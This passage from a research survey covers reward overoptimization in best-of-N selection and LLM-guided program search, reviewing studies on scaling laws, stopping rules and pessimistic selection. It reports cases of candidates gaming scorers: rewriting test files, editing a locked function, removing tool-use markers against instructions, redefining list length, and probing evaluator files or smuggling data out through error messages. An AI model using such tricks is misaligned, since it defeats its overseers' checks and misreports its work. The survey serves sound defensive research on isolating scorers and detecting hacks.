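In 2022, Gao and colleagues published the first careful measurements of how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human ratings were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train proxy reward models with three million to three billion parameters. Finally, they selected answers with a proxy and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

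The gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N results with a simple curve, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For example, if quality peaked at 2.5 nats (about 33 candidates), it would return to that of an unselected answer at about 10 nats (about 60,000 candidates). The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

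Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. Independent Gaussian errors can't explain it, because they would let quality rise indefinitely. Larger proxies and more training data both gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The fitted constants are specific to this setup, and the experiment can't measure mistakes in the human judgements that the gold model replaces.

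*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* doesn't give a clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The gain in true quality was roughly proportional to

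√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in their results.

The theory behind it treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, as in the winner's curse example. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers and carries no information about the rest, so the gain can't exceed that from picking the best answer covered. That maximum grows only as the square root of log M. Taken literally, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons. Best-of-N uses about log N − 1 nats, so the formula also implies that N can usefully grow only as some power of the number of comparisons, and going further risks overoptimization.

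### Finding the point to stop

If quality rises and then falls, a designer can try to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking as a fall in expected true reward while the expected score and the KL divergence continue to rise. They call the setting at the peak the hacking threshold. The setting is the number of candidates for best-of-N and, for soft selection, how strongly the final choice favours high scores.

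Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem states that, as selection gets stronger, true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. This allows four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. They describe the rise and fall as inevitable, but the theorem also allows steady improvement.

The theorem also seems to need a stronger condition than the stated one, that true reward is bounded and non-negative. In the glitch example, quality rises, falls and rises again as N increases. The example would still follow this pattern if we made it meet the stated condition by giving quality limits far from its average and adding a constant to make every value positive. A single turning point is guaranteed if the average quality of answers at each score changes direction at most once as the score increases. In the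 glitch example it changes direction twice, falling where the glitched answers begin and then rising again among them.

The method they build on this theorem, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards. It converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1 and looks for the N at which one more candidate makes no difference to the expected true reward r(u):

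∫ r(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

The middle factor is positive only when u is above e^(−1/N), which is the 99th percentile when N = 100. Increasing N beyond 100 therefore moves probability from the lower 99% of answers to the top 1%. Quality stops improving when answers in the top 1% are no better, on average, than the answers they replace.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy score and true reward among the highest-scoring ones. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N, starting at around 50 candidates. They built the error into the scorer, so this test shows only that the method works on a known problem. In a second test, the errors came from training the proxies on noisy labels, and tuned soft selection again reached the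 peak true reward without the later decline. When a proxy was at odds with the true reward across its whole range, the best setting was to ignore it and return an ordinary answer from the model.

HedgeTune needs true rewards for the calibration sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a judge model or from a stronger reward model that would take too much compute to run on every request. Errors in this second scorer would then affect the choice of N.

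### Penalizing unusual answers

Huang and colleagues ask how well any selection method could do with an imperfect reward model. They measure the reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error, ε², on the frozen model's ordinary answers. They prove that, in the worst case, every method falls short of an ideal policy by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

where C is the coverage ratio between the ideal policy and the frozen model. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and the scorer gives full marks to a worthless answer that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts. That mistake adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error. But if the ideal policy relies on answers that are equally rare, C is about 1,000 and the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.25, or a quarter of the whole scale. A rare excellent answer and a rare mistake can get the same top score, and no selection method can tell them apart from the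 score alone.

Best-of-N can match this limit only under strict conditions on coverage and with a well-chosen N. If N is too large, its performance gets worse. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that subtracts a penalty for making any answer much more probable than it was under the frozen model. The penalty is based on the χ² divergence, which equals the average ratio of new to old probabilities minus one. The ideal distribution under this penalty gives no probability to answers below a cutoff score and multiplies the probability of each answer above it by a factor that rises linearly with the score. The strength of the penalty determines this distribution, and drawing more candidates only approximates it more closely, so quality doesn't deteriorate as N grows. In tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-N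 but levelled off under InferenceTimePessimism.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this approach penalizes all unusual answers alike, including good ones. Their alternative, called caution, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model. They train a small network on ordinary answers from the frozen model to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network predicts less accurately for answers unlike those in its training set, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The selector subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward and picks the answer with the highest result.

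Yu and colleagues tested the method with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 candidates per problem. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test it on unfamiliar tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
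| Caution penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination gave the best results and lost little accuracy at N = 512. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty alone did better. Used alone, the penalty picks the most familiar-looking answer and ignores the reward model's score, yet it beat the reward model on all three benchmarks. This suggests that the reward model was a poor guide on these tasks and that much of the benefit came from avoiding strange answers. The method would presumably work less well when correct solutions look unusual or errors look ordinary.

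### Is tuned best-of-N good enough?

Sriraman and Block prove that plain best-of-N is optimal if the designer chooses N well. Their conclusion is more favourable than that of Huang and colleagues, but the two papers define success differently. Huang and colleagues measure the average true reward of the selected answer. Sriraman and Block measure its win rate, which is how often it beats a fresh answer from the frozen model, with a tie counting as half a win.

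A method can be optimal for win rate and still give poor average reward. Suppose selection returns an answer slightly better than usual 98% of the time and a disastrous one 2% of the time. The disasters reduce the win rate by at most two percentage points, however bad they are. But if each disaster loses 100 times as much reward as an ordinary improvement gains, average reward falls.

The papers also measure the scorer's accuracy differently. Sriraman and Block count how often the scorer ranks two ordinary answers in the wrong order. A reward model that gets every comparison right but reports its scores on the wrong scale has no error by this measure, though its squared error can be very large. Such a model still works well for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block argue that their measure is closer to practice because developers usually train reward models on comparisons.

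Their case has some experimental support. They note that in tests by Huang and colleagues, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the pessimistic algorithm, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed. For tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, win rate and average reward are equivalent measures of success, and Huang and colleagues also find tuned best-of-N optimal. Win rate is a reasonable measure for a chat assistant whose worst answers are merely unhelpful. Average reward is more informative when a single bad output can do serious damage, as long as the reward reflects the size of the damage.

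According to both papers, quality deteriorates when N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalizes a policy for making answers more than M times as likely, where M is a limit the designer sets. They prove that its win rate doesn't decline as N grows, and show that the χ² method can do arbitrarily worse by this measure.

### Judges that agree overall but choose poorly

Choosing N well requires knowing how accurate the scorer is, and the usual accuracy figures can be misleading. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores, which developers might consider acceptable. But picking the answer it scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that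 perfect selection would have given.

Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to better answers than others from every model, and the judge's scores reflected this. About 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts, which doesn't help a selector choose among answers to the same prompt. Among those answers, the correlation was only 0.27.

The judge also gave many identical scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the selector picks at random and gets an average quality of about 0.74.

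Asking the judge to compare two answers directly recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement that selection achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The second figure is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, though both methods were tested on the same pairs. Landesberg found that the advantage didn't always carry over to choosing among four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

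When a judge gives candidates tied scores, selection becomes a random choice, which wastes computation but leaves average quality unchanged. Overoptimization is a different failure that requires a scorer to distinguish between candidates and be wrong about the ones it ranks highest.

### Robots steered by a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that also uses best-of-N, but to choose the movements of a simulated robot arm. A frozen model uses camera images and written instructions to propose up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates each sequence and scores it for safety and progress on the task. The arm carries out the start of the highest-scoring sequence, and the process repeats.

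The researchers introduced errors into the verifier's simulation. In one version, object positions were off by about ten centimetres. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly to commands. With these faulty verifiers, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, across 60 task settings and all three types of error. A perfect verifier raised it to 49.8%. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty verifiers and to 4.5% with the perfect one.

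Selection with a faulty verifier still helped on average, but in some tasks more candidates made the results worse. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda and the verifier misjudged positions, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. In a banana-placing task, violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues picked these tasks because they showed the effect clearly, and each percentage comes from only ten attempts.

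A further test shows how more candidates can reduce safety. The researchers rejected every movement the verifier predicted to be unsafe, then checked the selected movements in an accurate simulation. The number of unsafe selections rose from 95 to 161 as the number of candidates rose from five to 75. The larger sets contained more dangerous movements that the verifier wrongly predicted to be safe, and some of these also had the highest scores for progress. Applying the verifier's predictions more strictly could not remove them.

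The statistical remedies gave mixed results. With 75 candidates and a simulated arm that responded too weakly, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. It made less difference when the verifier misjudged positions. Adjusting the relative weights of safety and progress helped considerably in one group of tasks. But when the simulated arm responded too weakly, this adjustment reduced safe completions and increased violations across the tasks set aside for evaluation.

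### Where the errors came from

In the robot study, Khattar and colleagues introduced the errors before the model proposed any movement. The verifier's simulation was reset before the robot acted, so no candidate could change how the verifier scored the next one. In the language-model experiments, the proxies acquired their errors during training. Selection found these errors by comparing many candidates, and the frozen model did not need to know that a scorer existed. A random number generator would produce the same winner's curse, as it could in the Gaussian example.

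A result from Gao and colleagues is consistent with this account. When they compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters under the same reward model, quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger model might have shown more overoptimization if the effect depended on a model's ability to work out the scorer's weaknesses. However, two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was capable by current standards.

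An answer can still mislead a judge by accident, for instance by sounding confident, and selection will favour it if the judge scores it higher. None of these experiments tested a model that writes misleading answers on purpose. Gao and colleagues treat deliberate manipulation of the proxy as a separate problem. They consider their models "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies" and warn that their fitted curves may not hold for models that are.

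## When candidates act before they are scored

A scorer can read a candidate before it runs or grade the result afterward. A patch may exploit errors in a judge model that only reads it, and its comments may mislead the judge, but it cannot alter the judge because none of its code has run. A patch that runs before it is scored can change the tests, data or measurement software that its score depends on.

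Most systems that select code run it first, because reading a program often doesn't show whether it compiles, whether it works, or how fast it is. Program search relies almost entirely on measurements from such runs, so most of the evidence about candidates that interfere with their scorers comes from program search.

### A patch that rewrites the tests

In the calendar example, three of the eight patches did not compile. Suppose one of those three instead compiles, leaves the leap-year bug unfixed, and overwrites the file of expected results so that every comparison succeeds.

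If a judge model reads the patches before any of them runs, it can see the edit to the test file. The judge may mark the patch down for the edit, or it may accept a comment that the old expected results were out of date. Either way, the file changes only after scoring, and only if the selector picks the patch and the developer applies it. Scoring before execution therefore keeps the altered tests from affecting the current choice, but once the patch is applied, any system that uses the project's tests to score later patches will use the altered ones.

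If the system runs the patches first, the outcome depends on how it handles the test file. If each patch runs in its own fresh copy of the project and is checked against that copy's tests, the new patch passes all twenty tests. It then ties with the correct patch and the one that special-cases the three leap days, so the developer's chance of receiving the correct fix falls from one in two to one in three.

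If all eight patches share one folder of tests and the rewriting patch runs first, the three patches that broke other functions also pass every test. Six patches then tie, and the chance of selecting a correct fix falls to one in six. The rewriting patch's own chance of selection falls from one in three to one in six. The selector uses only the ranking, so a change that raises every score doesn't help the patch that made it. Altering the tests helps a patch most when only that patch is scored on the altered tests.

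The system could also restore the original test file before each test run. The patch that rewrites the test file then fails the tests for 29 February, and the correct patch again ties only with the one that special-cases the tests. Restoring the file doesn't prevent every alteration, however. If the patched program and the tests run in the same process, the program may be able to replace the in-memory copy of the function that compares results.

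### Judging plans by the current reward function

Scoring before execution resembles a design that Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. They trace the idea to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves. At time k, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent chooses its actions to maximize

R(S_(k+1); Θ_(k+1)) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

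Here S_t is the state of the world at time t, Θ_t describes the reward function in force at that time, and m is the last step. The agent can raise this sum by improving the later states or by changing the later reward functions. A current-RF agent predicts the same future states but grades all of them with the reward function it has now:

R(S_(k+1); Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

Under this rule, a plan to overwrite the expected results gets no credit for passing the altered tests later. The predicted program still crashes on 29 February, so it fails the current tests.

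Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles changes the rewards directly. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both objects valuable and then collects both. A current-RF agent has no reason to use the tiles. If it takes into account that a corrected reward function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though its present reward function would govern all its later actions, it doesn't avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds once corrected.

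The guarantee for this second agent depends on two conditions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend only on the state of the world, not on what happens to the reward function. A judge model that reads patches may fail the second condition, for example by giving a patch a high grade because it "repairs" the tests.

The parallel with selection is also limited because a current-RF agent grades predicted outcomes, whereas a reward model usually grades the proposal itself. A reward model that does not predict what the patch would do to the test file can overrate the patch. The robot verifier that Khattar and colleagues studied is closer to a current-RF agent because it simulated each movement before the arm made it, but selection still favoured movements that the simulation wrongly predicted to be safe.

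Everitt and colleagues also assume an agent that chooses actions for the reward they will bring. In best-of-N, the frozen model doesn't need to plan for the score, because the selector chooses the output. A single round of selection also has no later actions that a changed reward function could redirect, so the two versions of the agent behave alike.

Finally, the design removes only the motive to change the reward function. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with its inputs as a separate problem and give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and uses it to appear to have arrived. The current reward function would score that plan highly if it depended only on the reported position. They also leave open how to specify a good reward function. In selection, then, misleading the scorer and exploiting it both remain possible.

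### Five scorers under search

Program search with a frozen model shows how often such errors decide the outcome. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 logged runs in which gpt-5-mini proposed programs for five tasks. Each of three search methods made 40 runs per task, with 200 rounds per run. Because a program might score highly without doing its job, the researchers reran leading programs and checked how much of the task each had completed.

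One task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The highest-scoring program got 21,277 by scheduling only three of them. The best programs that scheduled all 300 scored about 4,400. With the exploit included, one search method appeared to do 5.06 times as well as independent sampling from the same model, but only 1.02 times as well without it.

Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the work. The table shows how many of the runs the researchers checked had the fault in their best program. Cloudcast plans how to broadcast data as cheaply as possible, and PRISM schedules requests to language models.

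| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs affected | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | Exploiting |
| Cloudcast | No data sent | 2 of 113 | Exploiting |
| Cloudcast | A false price | 2 of 113 | Misleading |
| PRISM | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 | Exploiting |
| Circle packing | No such fault found | 0 of 120 | None |
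| Heilbronn triangle problem | No such fault found | 0 of 120 | None |

The false price differs from the other faults because the program itself supplied the wrong information that the scorer used. Cloudcast's simulator calculated the cost from the network description that came with each plan, not from the real network, so a plan that listed cheaper connections received a lower bill. Rerunning the program reproduced the false price, and the researchers found the fault only by comparing the described network with the real one.

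The scorers for the two geometry tasks checked that an output was valid before grading it. The Heilbronn scorer, for example, rejected any answer that placed a point outside the triangle. PRISM's logs recorded how many requests each program answered, so Oved and colleagues could exclude the faulty programs. Without that filter, picking the best run would have returned a faulty program under all three search methods.

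The transaction exploit was the best program in only 2.5% of runs, but a user who keeps the best result from many runs will receive it if it appears once. It also spread within runs, as expected from compounding over generations. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received its score.

The exploit did not appear when the researchers repeated the transaction task with another model, gemini-2.5-flash. All 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction. The difference between 3 in 120 and none in 118 could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that Gemini is less prone to this exploit. However, three of Gemini's winning Cloudcast programs misreported their price.

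### A missing length check

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for ways to save memory when a language model reads a long prompt. The model stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. An eviction policy determines which tokens to drop, and a good one frees most of the memory without making the model's answers much worse. The search scored each policy by the model's accuracy on a set of long-prompt tasks.

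Two of the runs had a reported score of 95.6, the same as with no compression, because both policies had kept the entire cache. The code was supposed to sort the tokens and return the top k, the number allowed. A mutation had removed the few characters that truncated the sorted list, so the function returned every token. The evaluator didn't check how many tokens were returned, and the model answers well when it has the full cache.

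This is the simplest form of exploiting. The program changed nothing in the evaluator and gave it no false information. The missing characters look like an ordinary mistake, but selection would have favoured them whatever the cause. After the researchers repaired the two programs and the evaluator, the policies scored 68.2 and 27.0 in a test that discarded 88% of the cache, compared with 84.6 for the paper's main policy.

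A later run of 1,500 rounds produced the same fault in a different part of the program. The starting file marked one block as open to editing and placed the function that returned the top k outside it. By round 1,073, the search had found an honest policy that scored 90.7 on its held-out evaluation. At round 1,264, a new top candidate scored 95.6 because the model had rewritten the supposedly locked function to return every token again, and the search discarded the honest policy.

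This run used OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve applied the model's edits without checking whether they fell inside the markers, and nothing in its default prompt indicated that any part of the file was off limits. The rewrite therefore isn't good evidence that the model set out to break a rule.

This case falls between exploiting the scorer and altering it. The evaluator's own code stayed the same, but the locked function enforced the memory limit, and the designers had relied on it as a fixed part of the test. If the function counts as part of the scorer's surroundings, rewriting it is an alteration.

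### Removing a detector's markers

A clearer alteration occurred in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system by Zhang, Hu and colleagues. In this system, a frozen model repeatedly rewrites the code of its own coding agent, building on versions that score well. The researchers asked the system to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools it had never run. Their detector looked for markers that the agent's software wrote into the record whenever a tool was used. Although the instructions said to leave the markers alone, one version of the agent got a perfect score by removing them. The detector still worked as written but no longer had the data it needed.

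In the marker case, unlike the case of the locked function in the KV-cache search, the model had explicit instructions not to make the change. This is still a single case, and one successful version doesn't show how often the system would produce another.

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) later used the Darwin Gödel Machine as a baseline and found a less dramatic problem with its scores. The researchers evolved harnesses (the prompts, tools and control software around a model) for writing secure code. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised the share of secure solutions by 20 percentage points on the 30 tasks used for the search, but did not raise it on 30 held-out tasks with unfamiliar kinds of fault. The paper's own method gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20 on the held-out ones.

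These harnesses may have scored well without exploiting a bug, because a set of 30 tasks can reward changes that help only with those tasks. The calendar's three leap days similarly rewarded a patch that recognized them. The sets are also small, so a difference of 3.3 points is about one task. But the comparison shows why a high score on the search tasks, even a legitimate one, is weak evidence of how a program will perform elsewhere.

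### What AlphaEvolve's users reported

Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve could not edit its evaluator, but it still frequently failed by raising the score without making useful progress, which the paper calls reward hacking.

One user reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list and "updated the meaning of length". Python allows this because its standard length function calls a method defined by the object's own class. An evaluator that uses this function to count the items in an answer is therefore running the candidate's code, which can return a false count even though the evaluator's own code hasn't changed.

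One mathematician said that often when they thought a search was going well, "it was cheating". Participants usually found such problems by starting a short experiment, looking at the constructions it produced and then running a corrected version. They judged progress mostly from these constructions, charts and pictures, since the programs could be more than 1,000 lines long.

The evidence comes from interviews and discussion logs. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many experiments contained a reward hack, and most of them work for Google DeepMind, which built AlphaEvolve. But their account shows that experts repeatedly met these failures in their own research problems, not only in tests designed to provoke them.

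### Searches that left the scorer alone

Opportunities to exploit a scorer are common. Researchers examined 1,968 environments from benchmarks for AI agents and found that 323 of them, about one in six, were exploitable. That figure doesn't measure how often systems use these opportunities.

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this happens. The paper compares three search methods on two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs on machines. Each method ran five times per task with each of three frozen models, 90 runs in total. The evaluator used hidden test cases. The candidate programs ran as ordinary processes on the same computer as the evaluator, and the operating system did not stop them from accessing its files.

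During these runs, 131 evaluations failed, and 120 of the error messages exposed the evaluator's full file path. The researchers searched the recorded programs, scripts and model reasoning for attempts to use the path, and reviewed every suspicious item by hand. No program or script referred to the path or read a file outside its own folder, and none of the models' recorded reasoning mentioned the evaluator's file.

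An audit of 90 runs can't rule out rare behaviour. If the runs were independent and equally likely to misuse the location, finding no cases would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3% per run. The transaction exploit appeared in 2.5% of runs, and at that rate a set of 90 runs would contain no cases about one time in ten. The runs also didn't all have the same opportunity, because OpenEvolve, one of the three methods, showed the model an error message only if OpenEvolve later chose the failed program as a parent.

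The models did test other limits. In one run, the model checked whether its error messages would come back to it, then wrote a program that simulated about 150 packing rules on sequences it had generated itself and returned the rules' rankings in an error message. In a second run, the model sent back the program's internal counters in the same way. Both runs got extra information out of the evaluation, but neither obtained the hidden test cases.

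Other runs included three attempts to reconstruct those cases from the scores, for example by guessing the random number generator's seed. All three failed. One model's output reported success, but only 1.1% of its values matched the hidden ones, about the rate expected by chance.

The record was less favourable on a separate task, finding equations that fit scientific data. In an early run, a candidate used a location exposed in an error message to find the training data, which that version of the search was not supposed to see. Peng and colleagues replaced the affected set of runs and restricted the error messages. In a run of a different version of the search, a script looked for the evaluator's source code in several folders and tried to load it, despite an instruction to stay in its own directory. The attempt failed, and the model didn't try again.

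The audits found several attempts to learn about the scorer but none to alter it. A program that reads hidden data can fit its answers to the test, which makes exploiting easier but doesn't change the test. All three models were small and inexpensive, and Peng and colleagues did not test stronger ones.

### Isolating the scorer

The most direct way to keep candidates from altering the scorer is to put it beyond their reach. For the calendar program, the system could run each patch in a sealed environment, collect its answers, and compare them with the expected results on another machine. A patch that overwrote the test file inside the sealed environment would then change only an unused copy.

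The kind of data a candidate can send to the evaluator matters as much as the barrier between them. A candidate that can send only plain numbers and text can't redefine the length of a list, because the evaluator counts the items itself, but it can still send wrong numbers. Even with a sealed environment, Cloudcast's false prices would reach the scorer unchanged unless the scorer used its own description of the network.

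Information also passes from the evaluator back to the model. After the early incident, Peng and colleagues returned only the type of an error and its place in the candidate's program, with a short explanation if the evaluator had rejected the program itself. They withheld printed output and full error reports. This closed the route through which models had sent values back to themselves, but it also gave an honest model less help in finding its mistakes. They note that the rules on file access still depended on an audit afterward, and that enforcing them would require a sandbox with explicit access controls.

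Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will be enough in the long run, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences, so they look for designs that remove the motive to tamper. Freezing a model's weights stops it from becoming more capable through training, which makes isolation easier to rely on. But the number of attempts can still grow, and the programs they build on can grow too. A flaw that one candidate in a million would find is unlikely to matter in best-of-ten but quite likely to matter in a search that runs for weeks.

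### Separate checks for hacks

Isolation doesn't stop candidates from exploiting or misleading the scorer, so designers also check whether a high-scoring candidate has actually done the task. The simplest checks are rules about the output. Poudel and colleagues changed their evaluator to require that a policy keep exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no duplicates and no positions outside the prompt. Policies that keep whole blocks of tokens follow a slightly looser rule. A policy that breaks the rule counts as invalid instead of receiving a low score, so good accuracy can't compensate for ignoring the memory limit. Poudel and colleagues also propose rejecting any edit outside the marked block and telling the model about this restriction.

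Someone has to anticipate a fault to write such a rule. AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent, a language model that reads an experiment's setup and looks for known ways to cheat before the search begins. Bäuerle and colleagues describe the agent as a valuable safety net for common patterns, but new hacks still emerged during the searches. They do not report how many hacks the agent caught.

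A check can also cover how a candidate got its result. Everitt and colleagues analyse reward functions that depend on the whole history of actions and observations. In principle, such a function can withhold reward as soon as an agent departs from an acceptable way of doing the task. For a patch, this would mean inspecting its edits as well as its test results, and rejecting it if it touched the test file. But the original reward function can't penalize an agent that has already replaced it. The check therefore has to run where the patch can't alter it, and ideally before the patch runs.

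Any check misses some exploits, and selection can still pick those. In the earlier example, each candidate had a one-in-1,000 chance of being a top-scoring exploit, and best-of-1,000 returned one 63% of the time. Suppose a check removes 95% of exploits before selection and misses the rest at random. With 1,000 candidates, the system then returns an exploit about 5% of the time. With 100,000, it returns one more than 99% of the time, because a sample that large almost always contains an exploit that the check missed.

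If the system checks only the winner out of 1,000 candidates, it returns an undetected exploit about 3% of the time, but it returns nothing on the 60% of requests where the check rejects the winner. If it instead moves on to the next-best candidate after each rejection, the rate of undetected exploits rises back to 5%.

Both calculations assume that the check's misses are random. A check that systematically misses one exploit doesn't reduce that exploit's chance of winning. For example, a check that accepted one of the 69 programs at the top of the transaction run based on its method would have accepted all of them.

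It therefore helps to keep at least one measurement out of the selection. SWE-bench's hidden tests were that measurement for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Once designers use such a test to choose between candidates, it becomes part of the scorer, and they need a new test to measure the result.

Checking can take few extra runs. Oved and colleagues reran a program only if its score would have beaten the best valid one so far, which took about six extra runs per search instead of 200. They suggest recording during the search how much of the task each program completes. This would have made all of their repeat runs unnecessary, although detecting Cloudcast's false prices would still have required a comparison with the real network.

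## Whose incentive it would be

Selection can return an exploit that the model wrote by accident. In the KV-cache search, a policy won because its code was missing a few characters, and it would also have won if the model had left them out on purpose. An exploit in the output therefore doesn't show which part of the system, if any, had an incentive to produce it. Researchers have proposed several exact definitions of incentives and agents, which often distinguish the frozen model from the combined system when applied to best-of-N.

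### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, separate three claims that people often confuse. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

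Their main example is a news recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Some readers are easier to predict than others, so the recommender could raise its accuracy by driving the unpredictable ones away. This incentive exists whatever the training method, but it stays hidden if the method considers only the current prediction, because readership changes later. A method that compares whole recommenders after a period of use can reveal it. Even then, the recommender may not act on it, perhaps because driving readers away is hard to learn or because better predictions bring larger gains.

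Hiding an incentive doesn't prevent the behaviour. Krueger and colleagues note that it may still occur incidentally.

These definitions were written for systems that learn. Plain best-of-N doesn't learn, so applying them to it requires a substitute for learning. A natural choice is to say that a sample reveals an incentive to the selector when at least one candidate shows the behaviour and gets a higher score for it. For example, the model writes the exploit described earlier once in 1,000 answers. A sample of 1,000 candidates is equally likely to include the exploit, and so to reveal the incentive, whether or not other answers score higher. But if 1% of answers score higher than the exploit, the selector will almost always pick one of those instead.

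In plain best-of-N, the frozen model never receives the scores, so handling more requests gives it no information about the incentive.

### A side effect that ordinary training ignored

Krueger and colleagues also tested which training methods reveal hidden incentives. They built "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive the method reveals. In one test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two random numbers at each step. Each number has an average of zero, and the loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for both numbers. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step.

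Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an average total loss of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has an average loss of about 1.25 on that number and zero on the first. The side effect lowers the average total loss, although the prediction that causes it adds about 0.25 to the loss at the step where the learner makes it.

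Stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training method, almost never found this. It adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the loss just measured. Raising the second prediction above zero increases that loss on average. The resulting reduction in loss comes one step later, on a different number, and isn't used to adjust the prediction that caused it.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trained many learners in parallel and compared them at regular intervals by their loss at the interval's last step. Each time, it overwrote the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, including their weights, and randomly varied settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose second prediction had been above 0.5 then had an easier first number to predict, so it tended to rank well and be copied. With large populations,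 the learners often ended up exploiting this side effect, although the researchers had changed neither the loss nor the task.

Larger populations failed more often because they contain more outliers, and shorter intervals because they allow more rounds of copying.

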